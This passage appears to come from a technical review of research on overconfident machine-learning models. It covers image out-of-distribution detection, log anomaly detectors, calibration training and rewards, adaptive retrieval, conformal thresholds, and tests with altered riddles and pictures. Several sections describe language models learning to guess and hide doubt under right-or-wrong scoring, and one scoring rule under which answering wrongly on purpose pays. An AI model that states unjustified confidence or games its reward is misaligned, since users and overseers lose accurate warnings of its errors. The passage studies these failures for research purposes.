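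They argue that a better formula cannot solve this, because uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity. To show the difference, they used ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug. These photographs are familiar, but the networks were much less confident about them because several labels could be right. The scores barely distinguished them from unfamiliar photographs, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

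The networks made the opposite mistake with pictures of striped textures, which are not among the ImageNet labels. They were as confident about these as about familiar photographs, and every confidence score tested did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. A designer who lowered the threshold to avoid false alarms on cluttered desks would let even more striped textures through.

This study examines already trained networks and does not vary how strongly the designers pushed them towards confidence. It suggests that some confident misses may instead occur because the network never learned the features that distinguish the anomaly. In those cases, removing the built-in confidence will not produce a warning.

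The argument is strongest as a warning against relying on confidence, since Li and colleagues accept that confidence-based detectors sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. Their success depends on whether the features that separate the known labels also happen to separate new images from familiar ones. Larger networks trained on more data tend to learn more such features. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score.

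*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes a similar limit for a detector that makes small changes to a network's weights and measures how much the network's predictions vary. The detector may miss an unknown image that closely resembles a known kind, because the predictions vary about as little as they do for a familiar image.

### Training with example outliers

A designer can instead collect unfamiliar images and train the classifier to give every label the same probability for them. This is called *outlier exposure*, and it resembles the priors that favor uncertainty on chosen context examples. Li and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new kinds of image on most of their tests, though not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy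 by more than 10% on altered images of familiar kinds of object. They concluded that training a network to be unsure about a wide range of inputs makes it worse at handling harmless changes.

A separate label for "something else" can also fail on anomalies that resemble a known label. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It recognised bottles and cans as something else, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

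Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, generate the outliers from the training images themselves. Their program compresses each image into a short list of numbers. It divides a space of random points into cells, one for each training image, and finds borders between neighbouring cells whose images differ sharply. It then blends the numbers on either side of such a border and turns the result back into an ambiguous image that fits no label well. These images make up half of each training batch, and the classifier is trained to assign them equal probability for every label.

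The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. With ten labels, the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 98% | 95% |
| House numbers | 84% | 13% |
| Classrooms | 77% | 30% |
| Textures | 86% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects, similar style) | 86% | 65% |

The network became far less confident about unfamiliar images and hardly less confident about familiar ones, but its error rate on familiar images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. Because the researchers changed the training, the experiment tests whether a designer can remove unjustified confidence. The improvement was smallest for the unfamiliar images most like the training data. In the reverse experiment, with a network trained on CIFAR-100, average confidence on CIFAR-10 images rose from 56% to 62%.

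The results on ImageNet were weaker. Average confidence fell on all five collections of unfamiliar images, for example from 47% to 39% on textures. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the network still accepted 63% of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 65% after ordinary training. Average confidence can therefore fall with little improvement in the warnings, which depend on how much the confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

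The ImageNet network also appears to have become overconfident about familiar images. Its average confidence on them rose from 80% to 89%, while its accuracy fell from 76% to 74%. This leaves a gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy, yet Tang and colleagues report a calibration error of less than 3 points. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap if both figures come from the same predictions, so one of them may have been calculated differently.

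### Confident misses in computer logs

Log anomaly detectors read the messages that computers record about their own operation and flag sessions that suggest a fault. In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) examined several detectors on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. When the detectors missed an anomaly, their average confidence in the wrong answer was often above 90%, but it was much lower when they raised a false alarm. As the researchers enlarged one network, its accuracy stayed above 99.9% and its calibration looked excellent, but its average confidence in the few remaining errors rose from 90% to almost 99%.

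Beyond these observations, Li, Wang and Lu also changed the training. Normal logs far outnumber anomalous ones, so a detector can reach a low loss by favouring "normal". When they gave more weight to errors on anomalous logs, the detector's average confidence when it was wrong fell from 99.6% to 71.8%. Changing the mixture of training examples had much less effect. This suggests that the imbalance in the loss caused a good part of the overconfidence. However, the new weights also change which sessions the detector gets wrong, so the two averages may describe different errors.

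Betthauser and colleagues at Cisco report a more detailed case in their October 2026 study of Lev-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. The model chooses among a set of answers, such as "ordinary" and "anomalous", and gives each one a probability. The researchers first trained it on questions about everyday text and then on about 40,000 examples involving logs. To train it to express uncertainty, they removed the deciding evidence from 256 of the early examples and set equal probabilities for all the answers as the target.

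The researchers kept one logging system, HDFS, out of the training and all later adjustments. HDFS stores files across many computers, whereas the three systems used to train the anomaly detector were supercomputers. On those three systems, Lev-3B had F1 scores between 88 and 99. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and 100 is perfect. On 115,013 HDFS sessions, Lev-3B scored only 43, though the best competing system scored 26.

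The next table shows how many errors each system made with at least 90% confidence. Jev, Microsoft Decision-1 and OpenAI Decisions are commercial models that received no example logs beforehand. The figures for OpenAI Decisions are estimates from a tenth of the sessions.

| System | Sessions with at least 90% confidence | Confident false alarms | Confident misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-3B | 98% | 84 | 2,105 |
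| Lev-3B with fitted temperature | 96% | 1 | 1,912 |
| Jev | 7% | 6,509 | 84 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 39% | 3,068 | 604 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 76% | 2,330 | 935 |

The commercial models mostly made the opposite mistake, so confident misses are not inevitable on unfamiliar logs. But they raised thousands of false alarms, which could lead operators to ignore the real ones.

Fewer than 2% of Lev-3B's confident answers were wrong, but the published scores imply that only about 2.9% of the HDFS sessions, or some 3,370, were anomalous. Lev-3B therefore confidently called about 62% of the anomalies normal. About 1.9% of the sessions it confidently called normal were anomalous, so its confidence did little to lower the risk from the 2.9% across all sessions.

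The problem shows up in another measure, log loss, which heavily penalises very confident wrong answers. Lev-3B's log loss on HDFS was 0.205. A program that ignored the logs and gave every session a 2.9% chance of being anomalous would have scored better, at about 0.132, though its designers would have needed to know the 2.9% rate in advance.

### Why one temperature cannot restore the warnings

Betthauser and colleagues then rescaled Lev-3B's probabilities. They chose a single temperature that worked well on separate data from familiar sources and applied it unchanged to HDFS. This lowered the log loss to 0.124 and removed all but one of the confident false alarms, but it removed only 193 of the 2,105 confident misses.

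Rescaling can leave a missed anomaly above 90% confidence if the original confidence was extreme. With a temperature of 2, for example, an anomaly that originally had a 95% probability of being normal drops to 81%, but one that started at 99.5% drops only to 93%. A higher temperature would bring more missed anomalies below 90%, but it would also bring more normal sessions below that level.

Suppose Lev-3B's score for "normal" exceeds its score for "anomalous" by 5 on a real anomaly and by 4 on a healthy session. The probabilities of an anomaly are then 0.7% and 1.8%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 raises these probabilities to 22% and 27%, but the healthy session's is still higher. Any threshold low enough to flag the real anomaly therefore also flags the healthy session.

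The same is true of every positive temperature, because rescaling preserves the order of the cases. Lev-3B's AUROC on HDFS was 0.752 before and after rescaling.

Changing the threshold did not help either. The threshold that worked best on the three supercomputers lowered the F1 score on HDFS from 43 to 28. The researchers also tried six ways of adapting the threshold to the spread of scores on HDFS without labels, but none beat the original 50%.

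The study does not establish why Lev-3B ranked the anomalies so poorly. Betthauser and colleagues did not train versions that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded confidence, so the study cannot show whether that reward caused the misses. The rescaling was an experimental change, but it altered only the stated probabilities. One clue is that a simpler version, trained only to detect anomalies and only on logs from two supercomputers, raised no false alarms on HDFS but found just 20% of the anomalies. Betthauser and colleagues conclude that the misses come from moving to a differently structured logging system, not from training on several tasks at once. Only one system was excluded from training, so it is hard to know how general this is.

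Adding 28,740 questions about other kinds of logs to the training data raised the detector's F1 score on HDFS from 25 to 43. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, so the gain came mainly from ranking more real anomalies among the most suspicious sessions, and the detector still missed many others. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

A repair can also use information that the final probabilities leave out. Li, Wang and Lu train a second network to reproduce the detector's internal features for sessions that the detector correctly called normal. If this network reproduces a new session's features badly, their method lowers the detector's confidence that the session is normal. Unlike temperature scaling, this can adjust two sessions with the same score differently, so it can change how sessions are ranked. They report that it substantially reduces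 overconfident errors on anomalies without making detection worse. It still depends on the detector's own features, so an anomaly whose features match those of a normal session would pass the check.

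## Experiments on how language models learn and use confidence

The Lev-3B study left open whether training had caused the confident misses. Cacioli (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* by training a language model with and without a filter that removed the questions it usually got wrong. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with about four billion parameters, and the general-knowledge questions came from the TriviaQA collection.

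### Training without doubtful examples

Gemma's stated confidence was initially of little use. It was close to the maximum for 97.7% of answers, although only 57.2% of them were right. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, was 0.554.

To produce better confidence figures, Cacioli had Gemma answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times. A question that Gemma never got right received a confidence target of 5%, one that it always got right received 95%, and the rest fell in between. Cacioli then trained Gemma to give its most common answer to each question along with that question's target. The original, preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that Gemma would not learn wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the low targets. Gemma had got 729 of the 893 discarded questions wrong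 all ten times.

The table shows the results on 1,000 new questions:

| | Before training | Trained with the filter | Trained without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |

A person who checked every answer given with less than near-maximum confidence would catch at most 16 of the 504 wrong answers with the filter, compared with about 385 of 503 without it. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

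Cacioli also trained a version on all 2,000 questions with the confidence targets randomly shuffled. Its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. Low targets therefore helped only when they were assigned to the questions Gemma got wrong.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a designer's data filter can suppress warnings in a language model, but it comes from one small model with one training run for each version. The registered plan was to stop after the first result, and Cacioli describes the second as exploratory. The filter also cut the number of training questions almost in half, and Cacioli did not train a version on 1,107 mixed questions to rule out an effect of size. The paper reports changes in AUROC of −0.052 and +0.168, while its tables imply −0.045 and +0.220, though the directions are the same.

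Gemma's confidence was nearly useless before training, so the filter had little warning to remove and mainly stopped Gemma from learning to give one. But Gemma's internal state already contained the relevant information, since a probe that read it before training reached an AUROC of 0.805.

The version trained without the filter still expressed confidence crudely. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers at 95% were right 77% of the time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions not used in the training, its AUROC was only 0.616, up from 0.535 before training.

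### Making a model unsure on purpose

Cacioli could restore the difficult questions by dropping the filter, but designers may not have any difficult questions with reliable answers. Hager and colleagues looked for a way to train confidence probes on easy questions alone. They used 1,000 questions about science and common sense, and each of their three language models answered more than 90% of them correctly.

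The researchers' solution was to impair each model temporarily. One method, *dropout*, randomly switches off parts of the network. The other, *unlearning*, runs training in reverse on easy questions so that the model partly forgets the answers. The researchers then train a probe to recognise wrong answers from the impaired model's internal state and apply it to the original model, whose answers do not change.

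The next table gives the calibration error of probes that read the model's state after it had answered. An error of 0.55 means confidence and accuracy differ by 55 percentage points on average. GPQA is the set of expert-level science questions mentioned earlier, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

| Model | Questions | Model's accuracy | Ordinary probe | With unlearning | With dropout |
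|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA | 25% | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.179 |
| | ARC-Easy | 93% | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.199 |
| Phi-4 | GPQA | 55% | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.237 |
| | ARC-Easy | 98% | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 12B | GPQA | 32% | 0.610 | 0.324 | 0.533 |
| | ARC-Easy | 97% | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.014 |

Both methods improved calibration on hard questions for every model, but usually made it worse on easy ones. With dropout, the probes for Llama and Phi-4 gave confidence estimates that were much too low on school science questions.

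Better calibration did not usually mean better sorting of right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Across 12 comparisons on two hard tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, dropout raised the AUROC in six and lowered it in six, and unlearning raised it in only four. The probes could still help a person decide which kinds of question to check. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so Llama's dropout probe must have given GPQA answers an average confidence of at most 43% and ARC-Easy answers at least 73%. If questions from the two tests were mixed together, a threshold between those averages would send many of the hard ones to a person, including some that Llama had answered correctly.

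Hager and colleagues ran a comparison much like Cacioli's. They trained ordinary probes for Llama on a set of easy questions with 90% right answers and on a set with every wrong answer removed. Removing the wrong answers raised the calibration error from 0.582 to 0.747 on GPQA and from 0.481 to 0.627 on MMLU-Pro. The AUROC rose on one test and fell on the other. These results support the view that filtering out errors produces overconfidence, but leave open how much the filtering harms the ranking of answers. With dropout, the filtering did not harm calibration.

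The type of uncertainty in the training examples also mattered. Probes trained to recognise ambiguous questions gave less reliable results, and the AUROC of Llama's probe on GPQA fell from 0.685 to 0.435. Ambiguity is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, while Llama's difficulty with GPQA comes mostly from a lack of knowledge, so training a probe to recognise ambiguity may not help it detect missing knowledge.

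### Why guessing pays

A model can also learn to hide doubt because of how designers score its answers, even when its training includes plenty of hard questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank whenever q is above zero.

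Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores about 70 and gives about 30 wrong answers. If it says "I don't know" to those 40 questions, it scores 60 and gives no wrong answers. A developer who compared only the scores would choose the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

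They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q exceeds t. When t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula). The model that guesses would then score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the model that abstains would still score 60. The calculation is Elkan's cost rule in another form, with t as the threshold for answering.

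The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of any real model's overconfidence comes from this incentive. Measuring that requires changing the reward and comparing the results.

### How rewards concentrate probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applied this to Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, with rewards from a separate model that scored response quality. The entropy of the first word fell steadily during training, and the responses became more alike.

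In Tomihari's explanation, the model's internal features point in similar directions for different prompts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 (1 would mean the same direction). When training rewards a word in one response, part of the update therefore makes that word more likely after other prompts too. The words the model produces are usually ones it already gave a high probability, so repeated rewards concentrate the probability further. Similarly, entropy minimisation on familiar images raised a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar ones. Tomihari measured how concentrated the probability was but did not test whether the added confidence was justified, and a narrower choice of first words may be only a change of style.

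Some designers reward certainty directly because doing so requires no answer key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, review several such methods and give two conditions for them to work. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and it must be more likely to be right on the given questions when it is more confident. When these conditions hold, the methods have improved results in mathematics and programming. But continued training can produce overconfidence and worse reasoning, much as the small reward for low entropy did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

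A related method rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten and the right answer four times, the method rewards the wrong answer. With further training, the wrong answer becomes more common and the disagreement that could have served as a warning disappears. Yang and colleagues report that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse. Later methods try to discard doubtful majorities, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

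### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses a method called RLCR, which keeps the point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one loses c².

If an answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals q, and that reward is q². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right. For example, if the chance is 25%, stating 25% earns 0.06 on average, while stating 95% loses 0.43.

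Like the Brier penalty, the logarithmic score rewards honest confidence when used alone. But when designers add it to the point for a right answer, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A guess with an honest 25% confidence would score -0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero. Under the Brier penalty, that wrong answer also scores zero, but the honest guess averages slightly more.

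The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on questions from a collection called HotpotQA. Each question normally requires two particular paragraphs. They removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the training contained many questions that the model could not answer reliably. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets that the training had not included:

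| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, and its calibration error equaled its error rate, as one would expect from a model that claims 100% confidence in nearly every answer. No confidence threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With RLCR, the AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets.

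Part of this gain came from asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward mattered more. When the model trained with the ordinary reward was asked for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, whereas RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

RLCR did not solve the problem on unfamiliar questions, where the average error of 21 percentage points is too large for a rule that accepts answers above 90% confidence. When the researchers collected several contradictory answers to a question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

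### Choosing a level of reliability

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) put the proposal by Kalai and colleagues into practice. The user sets a target accuracy, such as 90%, and the model answers or abstains, aiming for at least that accuracy on the questions it answers. An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same way whatever target the user set.

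He et al. traced much of the failure to a common training method's use of division to rescale rewards. The method takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for all responses to the same question, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. With a target of 50%, right responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn −1. With a target of 90%, they earn 1 and −9, which gives an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. In both cases the rescaled rewards are 1 and −1, so the target has no effect.

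Subtracting the average without dividing fixes this. The values become 1 and −1 for the lower target and 5 and −5 for the higher one. But very high targets produce penalties large enough to make training unstable, so the researchers multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. If b is 1 from the start, the rewards in the example become 0.5 and −0.5 for the lower target and 0.1 and −0.9 for the higher one. After subtracting the average, both pairs are 0.5 and −0.5, so the values again don't depend on the target. In the researchers' experiment with this setting, the model failed to tell the targets apart.

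With the complete method, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and on about 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight tests, rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% target.

The next table shows how far accuracy fell short of the target, in percentage points, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. The training used mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions.

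| Test | 4B model, ordinary reward | 4B model, confidence targets | 30B model, ordinary reward | 30B model, confidence targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

The remedy transferred well to MMLU-Pro, where the models already did fairly well, and hardly at all to SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for obscure facts. The smaller model got about 5% of those questions right when it had to answer all of them. Demanding greater reliability barely improved the answers it gave, since its shortfall was close to the 40 points or so expected if its accuracy had stayed at 5% at every target. It did abstain more often, which halved its losses under a score that penalises wrong answers, but it would still have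 scored better by never answering.

He and colleagues suggest that the model often gets such questions wrong because it lacks the facts, which leaves it with less information for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On difficult competition mathematics, by contrast, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

### Using confidence to decide when to look something up

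Confidence can also determine whether a model looks up information. In *adaptive retrieval*, a model first answers a question from memory and searches a library of documents only if its confidence is low. Skipping the search saves time and avoids documents that might mislead the model when it already has the right answer. The designer assumes that a question is easy if the model is confident about it.

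In November 2026, She, Deng and colleagues tested this assumption on medical questions in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*. They measured Qwen2.5-32B's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers. The last column shows how well this gap separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Test | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval every time | AUROC of confidence |
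|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, for medical licensing | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, for specialists | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was informative on the two tests where retrieval made little difference, but not on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. The paper's figures for this confidence measure on the specialist questions range from 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the sample and the analysis, and none would be useful for choosing when to search. Other measures, including agreement among repeated answers and confidence stated in words, did no better on these questions.

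In a test on 200 of the questions, retrieval based on the model's confidence gave 17.5% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for retrieval at random and 27.0% for retrieval every time. The model was apparently confident about many questions on which it needed help. An AUROC near 0.5 need not lead to this result, because if the model had been unsure about every specialist question, the program would have searched every time and gained the full benefit.

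She and colleagues tried to correct the confidence scores after training, but the best correction raised the AUROC on specialist questions only from 0.506 to 0.507. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the threshold, the best choice was to search on every question. They recommend this as the default when nobody has checked a model's confidence on the kind of question it will be asked. Always searching takes more time and, on a test like MMLU-Pro, slightly lowers accuracy.

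They also tested five larger and newer models, using 200 questions from each set and asking the models to state their confidence:

| Model | Accuracy, MedQA | AUROC, MedQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
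| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

She and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds for all five models, but only the first three clearly show it. The stated confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 was already close to useless on the licensing questions, so it could not get much worse on harder ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had the highest accuracy on MedQA but one of the lowest AUROCs, so greater accuracy did not ensure useful confidence.

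The experiment shows that a rule based on confidence can withhold help on difficult questions even when it looks reliable on ordinary ones. It does not show that training removed a warning, because it did not vary how these models learned their confidence.

### Guarantees based on easy questions

Designers can choose a threshold with *conformal* methods, which provide a mathematical guarantee about errors. In one simple version, the designer collects n questions with known answers and picks the lowest confidence threshold for which

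(wrong answers above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the error rate the designer will tolerate. The chance that the model answers the next question wrongly with confidence above the threshold is at most α. This holds for any model, however poor its confidence scores, as long as the new question comes from the same source as the n earlier ones.

That condition is easy to break. Llama 3.1 8B got about 7% of the ARC-Easy questions wrong, or roughly 71 in 999. The formula then gives 72/1,000, or 7.2%, which is below an α of 10%, so the designer could accept every answer. If users then asked questions like those in GPQA, the system would still accept every answer, and about 75% would be wrong.

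Some conformal methods try to adjust for a change in the questions by giving more weight to earlier questions that resemble the new ones. She and colleagues used this kind of weighting in one of their corrections. It detected that the specialist questions differed from the licensing questions but could not identify which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.503. On the MMLU-Pro questions, where confidence had worked well, the weighting lowered the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160, so wrong answers usually received higher scores than right ones.

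A designer can also make the system abstain whenever a question looks unlike the easy ones. For example, if 95% of easy questions receive a confidence above 90%, the system could answer new questions only above that threshold. If no hard question reaches 90%, the system abstains on all of them. This is safe, but the result follows partly from the designer's rule, so it does not show that the system can recognise its own errors. On GPQA, such a rule would also reject the quarter of Llama's answers that were right. The system would still answer a hard question that receives high confidence because it looks easy, such as a well-known puzzle with one detail changed.

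## Tests of AI models on inputs that only look familiar

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that the horse is named Sunday. If the cowboy rides out on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is one night after Sunday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick in this way. They gave both versions to nine language models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones.

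| | Right on real riddles | Right on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models did worse when the riddles were altered to be easier. About 91% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles relied on wordplay or some other unusual reading that the question no longer needed.

The cowboy riddle is one of the weaker tests, since a horse named Sunday can also leave on a Monday, and the researchers accepted that answer. A riddle about three doors is a clearer test. In the original riddle, the doors lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten in three years, and the lion's door is safest because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has not eaten in three days, so choosing the lion is wrong.

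The comparison with people is limited because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The rest solved only about half of the real riddles, so few of them can have relied on a remembered answer. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also give the horse's name without thinking.

### Memorised riddles and their altered twins

To test the role of memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve its altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity to the original text multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the real riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. Starting from the average scores, that would raise accuracy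 on the real riddle from 85% to 89% and lower it on the altered one from 51% to 44%.

Memorising a riddle was linked to better performance on the original but worse performance on its twin. If memorisation were only a sign of a better model, performance should have been better on both. The results suggest that a familiar text triggers the stored answer, which is right for the original and wrong for the twin. But the effects are modest, and the researchers had no control over which riddles the models had memorised.

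The models also differed a great deal from one another:

| Model | Real riddles reproduced almost word for word | Right on real riddles | Right on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
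| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles and were almost equally good at the original ones, yet they came first and last on the altered ones. Memorising a riddle therefore does not necessarily make a model misread the altered version, though the study cannot show why the two models differed.

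Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models were behaving sensibly. Almost every text that looks like a riddle is one, and a question about a cowboy who leaves on Monday could be a mistyped version of the famous riddle. This objection is much like the argument from a low base rate of anomalies, and it too depends on how strong the evidence against the expectation is. One changed word is weak evidence, but no typing error turns something that has cities but no houses (a map) into something that has cities, houses, trees and fish (the Earth).

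All nine models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so they did not write out intermediate steps first. Their instructions were to give one definitive answer and explain it in one sentence. Results could differ with reasoning switched on or with newer models.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, and its results hint that reasoning before answering helps. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 60% of the altered puzzles, and GPT-4o, which does not, solved 30%. Similar comparisons gave a gap of 10 percentage points between two Google models and 8 between two Anthropic models. However, the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, and even o3 got 40% of the puzzles wrong.

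One of the puzzles places three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that two collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never meet. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4. One model explained that it was reading the phrase as picking any direction, which gave users who read the explanation some warning that it had changed the question. The phrase is also odd enough that a person might read it the same way.

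Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instructed models not to use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions. This raised the scores of five open models by 5 to 10 percentage points, but most of the errors remained.

### Pictures with a part too many or too few

Counting the parts of a familiar object leaves less room for reinterpretation. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave five models slightly altered pictures, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. On a small set of unaltered pictures, all five answered every question correctly. On altered pictures in seven categories, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

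Accuracy was only 2% for animals with an extra leg. It was 51% for optical illusions, but those questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about the same. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11%. Some of the pictures were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

*CounterCount* is a 2026 test that makes the counting easier by using mostly small numbers of clearly visible parts. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears, and tested 16 models with reasoning switched off:

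| | Right on ordinary pictures | Right on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The figures for people are majority votes of 25 viewers per picture, which hide individual mistakes, but the gap between people and models is far too large for that to explain. The models chose among four answers, and they did only slightly worse when they had to supply the number themselves, with 46.8% right on altered pictures. The rise from 17% in 2025 to about 50% in 2026 does not measure progress, because the two tests use different pictures.

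Most of the errors came from expectation rather than poor counting. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the object's usual count 77% of the time. A test on ordinary pictures cannot reveal this, because the usual count is correct for those pictures. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6% of the altered ones right.

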